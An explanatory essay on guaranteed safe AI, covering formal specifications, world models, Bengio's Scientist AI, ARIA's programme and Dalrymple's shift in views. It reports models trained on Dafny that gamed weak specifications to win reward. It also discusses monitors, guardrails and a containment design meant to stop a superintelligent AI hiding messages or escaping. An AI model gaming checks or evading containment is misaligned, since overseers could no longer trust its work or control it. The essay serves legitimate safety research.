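The 2023 paper's forecast about proof search has held up well. The best result that Tegmark and Omohundro could cite at the time was a system that proved 82.6% of a set of known Metamath theorems. They suspected that automated theorem proving was in a "pre-revolution stage" and hoped that AI would soon prove properties of programs routinely. By May 2026, Aristotle had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for decades, with proofs in Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), another thesis that Tegmark supervised. Later in 2026, AI systems proved much more famous conjectures, again with versions that Lean checked.

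Mathematics is a favourable case because mathematicians already agree on how to state a famous conjecture. Translating a statement into formal language can still be hard. In one project Tan describes, a team of expert mathematicians needed a month to express a single key theorem in Lean before they could prove it. Software often has no agreed statement to translate. Someone who wants a sorting program might specify only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a proof checker will rightly accept a proof that it does.

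AI systems find such gaps when training rewards them for it. Tan trained open models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them whenever the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from programs that exploited weak specifications and did not do the intended job. Every accepted program met its specification, so a better proof checker would not have caught these programs. After Tan removed the flawed tasks and let the models revise their work, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

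Careful researchers make the same kind of mistake. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from their source. *Vero* partially guards against bad specifications by letting an agent submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or contradicts another one. This catches specifications that are too strict, but an empty list would still pass. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that no such check can show that a specification is complete or expresses what people meant, so they relied on human review for that.

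Tegmark and Omohundro divided producing verified code into discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and finding the proof. In 2023 they considered the last two the hardest. AI has since made both much easier, so writing the specification is now a larger share of the remaining work. Mistakes in the specification are also the least likely to be noticed, because code can still be proved to meet a wrong specification.

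They suggested starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, and leaving "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. The credentials requirement can be written in terms of the computer alone, but the extinction requirement needs a world model.

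## Can a world model be good enough to support a guarantee?

A world model can be inexact and still support a guarantee, but it must include everything that could make the AI's output unsafe. Engineers can probably meet that standard for a power grid. Nobody knows how to meet it for a conversation with a person, and biology lies somewhere in between.

### From no model to the laws of physics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models, like verifiers, by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

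| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they simplify the laws of physics without contradicting them |
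| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

A proof that a program sorts lists correctly comes close to level 5, since hardly any fact about the outside world could make it false. Proofs of physical safety can rarely reach that level, because almost any action does harm in some possible world. Level 4 would take an immense amount of computation, and physics alone would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, which people have to measure.

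Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For an economy or an ecosystem, proponents of guaranteed safe AI expect AI to do much of the modeling. A language model could write the world model as a program that people could read. AI could also learn the model from data, an approach Yoshua Bengio has worked on for years.

### Bengio's many theories

Models learned from data are often confidently wrong in new situations. Bengio proposes keeping all the theories that fit the data and weighting each by how plausible the data make it. Suppose two theories of how a new drug works both fit the trials so far. The first, weighted at 90%, implies a 0.1% risk of serious harm, and the second, weighted at 10%, implies a 20% risk. Someone who kept only the likelier theory would report a risk of 0.1%, but the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or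 about 2.1%.

Exact calculations of this kind are infeasible for a realistic number of theories, so a neural network has to approximate the weights. According to the 2024 paper, the approximation should improve with larger networks and longer training. The paper places the result at level 2, or at level 4 if the model passes further checks.

Bengio has since developed the idea into "Scientist AI", which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes in detail. One part of the system proposes theories about causes and effects, and the other estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is right. The system is meant to have no goals of its own. It could also serve as a guardrail for other AIs, blocking any action that is too likely to violate some plausible reading of the safety specification.

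The guardrail allows for several readings because, according to the paper, probably no one can write a foolproof specification, which might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. The paper concludes that people must accept less than a complete guarantee, as they do in aviation, where the target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and that AI is still far from having risk figures that precise. Bengio is therefore aiming for a weaker guarantee than the proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

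Bengio told 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including their lies and mistakes. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, describes a different way to prepare the training data. Measurements, the outputs of executed code and proved theorems count as facts. Every other statement is recorded as something a particular source said, and the AI has to infer from the evidence whether it is true.

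*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives this proposal a mathematical framework, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents as a formal safety case. According to Wiblin, Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be so solid in practice, or arrive in time.

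*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that Scientist AI still depends on a world model. Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks both for the world model and for drawing conclusions from it, and the 2025 proposal would begin by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. In theory, each question has a single correct probability given the evidence. A trained network only approximates that probability, so a guarantee would also need a limit on the network's error.

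### Small errors over many steps

A footnote in the 2024 paper shows how quickly an imperfect world model weakens a proof. Suppose someone has proved that an AI stays safe for n steps according to the model. At each step, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. The AI then stays safe in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

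At one step per second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes, and a year has about 31.5 million steps.

| Chance of a model error per step (ε) | Safe for 1,000 steps | Safe for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | at least 37% | no useful guarantee |
| 0.000001 | at least 99.9% | no useful guarantee |
| 0.00000000003 | over 99.999% | at least 99.9% |

These figures are minimums, because many errors in a model do no harm. But the proof cannot supply ε, so people have to estimate it from how well the model has matched the world so far. As with the self-driving car's test miles, it would take about three million steps without an error to show with 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million, and conditions would have to stay the same. The proponents consider this kind of evidence too weak when it comes from testing an AI. It is somewhat stronger for a physical model, since a power line behaves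 the same whether or not it is being tested.

The paper suggests approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before the period ends. It also suggests runtime monitoring, which compares measurements with the model's predictions and hands control to a backup system when they disagree. A monitor is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee applies only if the model is accurate, and the monitor helps to check that. Some critics disagree, arguing that nobody who really had a guarantee would need a monitor. Monitoring works well when errors first show up as small discrepancies, but it wouldn't help much if the first sign of an error were an outbreak of disease.

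### What people still have to read

Under guaranteed safe AI, the AI can stay opaque, but people must be able to understand the world model. If that model is a large neural network, inspecting it raises the same difficulties as inspecting the AI. The 2024 paper suggests favouring learned theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error.

Dalrymple proposes a different division in a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He wants every assumption in the world model to be an explicit scientific statement that people can understand. He would let the proof built on those assumptions be too complicated for anyone to follow, and let it use neural networks if it also shows that their errors are small. For example, the equations for fluid flow can be very hard to solve, but once a network proposes a solution, a computer can easily check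 how closely the solution satisfies them.

He thinks this is feasible because the best scientific theories are short, whereas the best engineering designs, such as computer chips, are enormously complicated. Even so, he expects auditing the relevant science to take many thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, with help from AI.

Some specifications would also require people to interpret the AI itself, such as the rule against advice that a chatbot *believes* to be harmful. This rule is appealing because it needs no detailed model of who follows the advice and in what circumstances. But it is weaker than a rule against harmful advice, because a chatbot that wrongly believes a dose of medicine is safe can recommend it without breaking the rule.

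Bengio would rather train an AI whose beliefs people can ask for than try to find beliefs inside a finished network, as interpretability researchers do. According to the summary of his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows.) This would be a great improvement if the training worked as intended, but checking that it had worked might well require interpretability.

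### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that using a world model just moves the original problem "around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

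The 2024 paper answers that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer, although stating an assumption doesn't make it true. Outsiders can challenge an assumption, such as that demand will rise by at most 4 MW, only if someone has stated it. Moving the problem is also worthwhile if it becomes easier, as it probably does for a power grid.

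The authors also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require accurate models of the world. If an AI can have such models, they reason, people can build them too. This argument is weaker than it seems, because people might not be able to read the AI's model. That model would also need to be accurate only about the plan the AI had chosen, while a safety model has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

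Other critics say that the most worrying threats involve biology or society, which nobody can model well enough. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but the proof covered only the software. A detailed simulation published in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Proponents reply that a guarantee requires a sound overapproximation rather than a precise simulation. A sound overapproximation is a deliberately cautious model that includes everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Such a model might establish only that a temperature will stay below 50°C, which can be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. Similarly, Dalrymple says his kind of model might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, even though it wouldn't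 predict the weather 15 years ahead.

However, a more cautious model can also rule out useful actions. If the operators of the power line allowed for a 12 MW rise in demand instead of 4 MW, the verifier would have to reject every proposal to charge the batteries. A sound model of people might have to allow for almost any reaction to almost any sentence, and then the verifier could approve only a chatbot that says nothing. Ammann accepts much of this. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, which include the general-purpose assistants most people use, because language is too open-ended. She recommends it for areas with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

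### Which DNA would a machine refuse to make?

Whether a world model can support a guarantee depends heavily on exactly what is being guaranteed, as the proponents' favourite biological example shows. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI would not synthesize biochemical designs unless they were "provably safe for humans", and that DNA synthesis machines would not run "without a proof of safety". Hatfield-Dodds said this would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

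Omohundro replied in 2025 that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe. He said they had assumed a whitelist, drawn up by a biosafety board for example, and wanted proof that a machine could make only the DNA on it. That is far easier, because the machine only has to compare each request with a list. But the proof would not show that the listed DNA is safe, so if the board approved a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine would make it.

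The sentence about synthesis machines can be read that way, but the phrase "provably safe for humans" is hard to reconcile with a whitelist. The 2024 paper, which Omohundro also signed, is even harder to reconcile with one. One passage mentions machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which suggests a blacklist. A blacklist is also easy to check, but it wouldn't stop a pathogen newly designed by an AI. Example 4.7 goes much further, with a world model that covers "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology" and an AI that verifies for each sequence that the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit. This is close to what Hatfield-Dodds criticised.

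Ammann has also defended an ambitious version, in which she suggests checking whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting the virus if so. Because this check overapproximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she says it is too hard for current technology. It would be sound only for the kind of harm it models, since a toxin can hurt people without a virus entering their cells.

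Dalrymple now prefers to avoid the question. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he would verify that an automated factory makes only protective equipment, such as masks, rather than try to verify that a genetic code is harmless. The factory specification is much easier to write, but the equipment protects people only after someone has made a pathogen.

### What happened at ARIA

Dalrymple's programme at ARIA originally aimed to settle these questions by building a gatekeeper and showing that it could work in a physical setting such as an electricity grid or a supply chain. The programme has since cancelled most of the work that would have tested this.

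ARIA made its first cut in November 2025, to the machine-learning work. Dalrymple told ARIA he had already thought that, more likely than not, no team would win the £18m set aside for that work. ARIA then cut the next round of funding for physical applications. It said the programme was meant to offer a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots, on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that progress in AI had proved this hypothesis wrong.

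Projects from the first round were allowed to finish, but there is little to report from them so far. The one ARIA highlights, SAILS, studies pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is still working with companies to build and test them. The groundwork is useful, but it doesn't show that a guarantee would hold in a real supply chain.

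The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. Ammann cites a good precedent, an earlier American programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

Software is also the easiest domain for world models, because code is already a formal object and the model mostly has to describe what an attacker can do. ARIA's stated reasons for focusing on software were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not a failed attempt to model the physical world. It still hopes to move on to physical systems, but the programme has postponed the hardest test of its original idea.

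Ammann's 2026 thesis is also more cautious than the original about what proofs can achieve. Ammann has doubts about direct proofs about neural networks that control a grid, and also says that verification of scientific models of the climate or epidemics may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so verifying consistency would be useful to scientists but could not support a safety guarantee by itself.

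### Why Dalrymple changed his mind

Dalrymple still believes that his original plan is technically possible. He thinks engineers could build a container that a superintelligent AI would not escape for at least 20 or 30 years. The AI would receive only problems with a single correct answer, so that it could not hide a message in its choice of answer. Designing a mask, for example, might require about 50 ranked criteria to break every tie. The AI could then only give the right answer or refuse. He estimates that tasks of this kind generate 5–12% of GDP. That is a lot of useful work, but far less than companies hope to get from AI.

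He no longer thinks it is realistic to expect every country with enough computing power to agree to use AI this way, as the plan assumed. His main reason is that China is trying to build its own advanced chipmaking machines and has reason to expect success. He also said in the interview that the programme had mostly produced theory, and that useful tools were due at the end of 2027 but would have had to be ready already to keep dangerous superintelligence from being deployed.

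He has also become much more willing to trust learned networks. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even with no further progress in alignment research, from 40–50% to 5–8%. He now expects many AIs to be well-intentioned and some to be dangerous. In his new plan, the well-intentioned ones would use formal proofs to show one another that their work is reliable and form a coalition against the rest.

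He gives three reasons for this trust. For years he has questioned new models about philosophy to see whether they were becoming wise, and in 2025 he began to think some were. He also cites experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated ways. He infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so training in one virtue should strengthen the others. Finally, he argues that companies have a reason to avoid misaligned models, because such models don't sell.

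This evidence falls far short of the standard he and his co-authors demanded in 2024. He admits that his conversations with models are evidence he "can't even transfer" to anyone else. The experiments with insecure code are just as much a warning, since they show that the effects of a little bad training can spread widely. He also thinks two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were steps in the wrong direction. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman.

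Bengio has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same few years of progress. He considers current models untrustworthy and, according to Wiblin, thinks it is absurd to race to have them design their successors.
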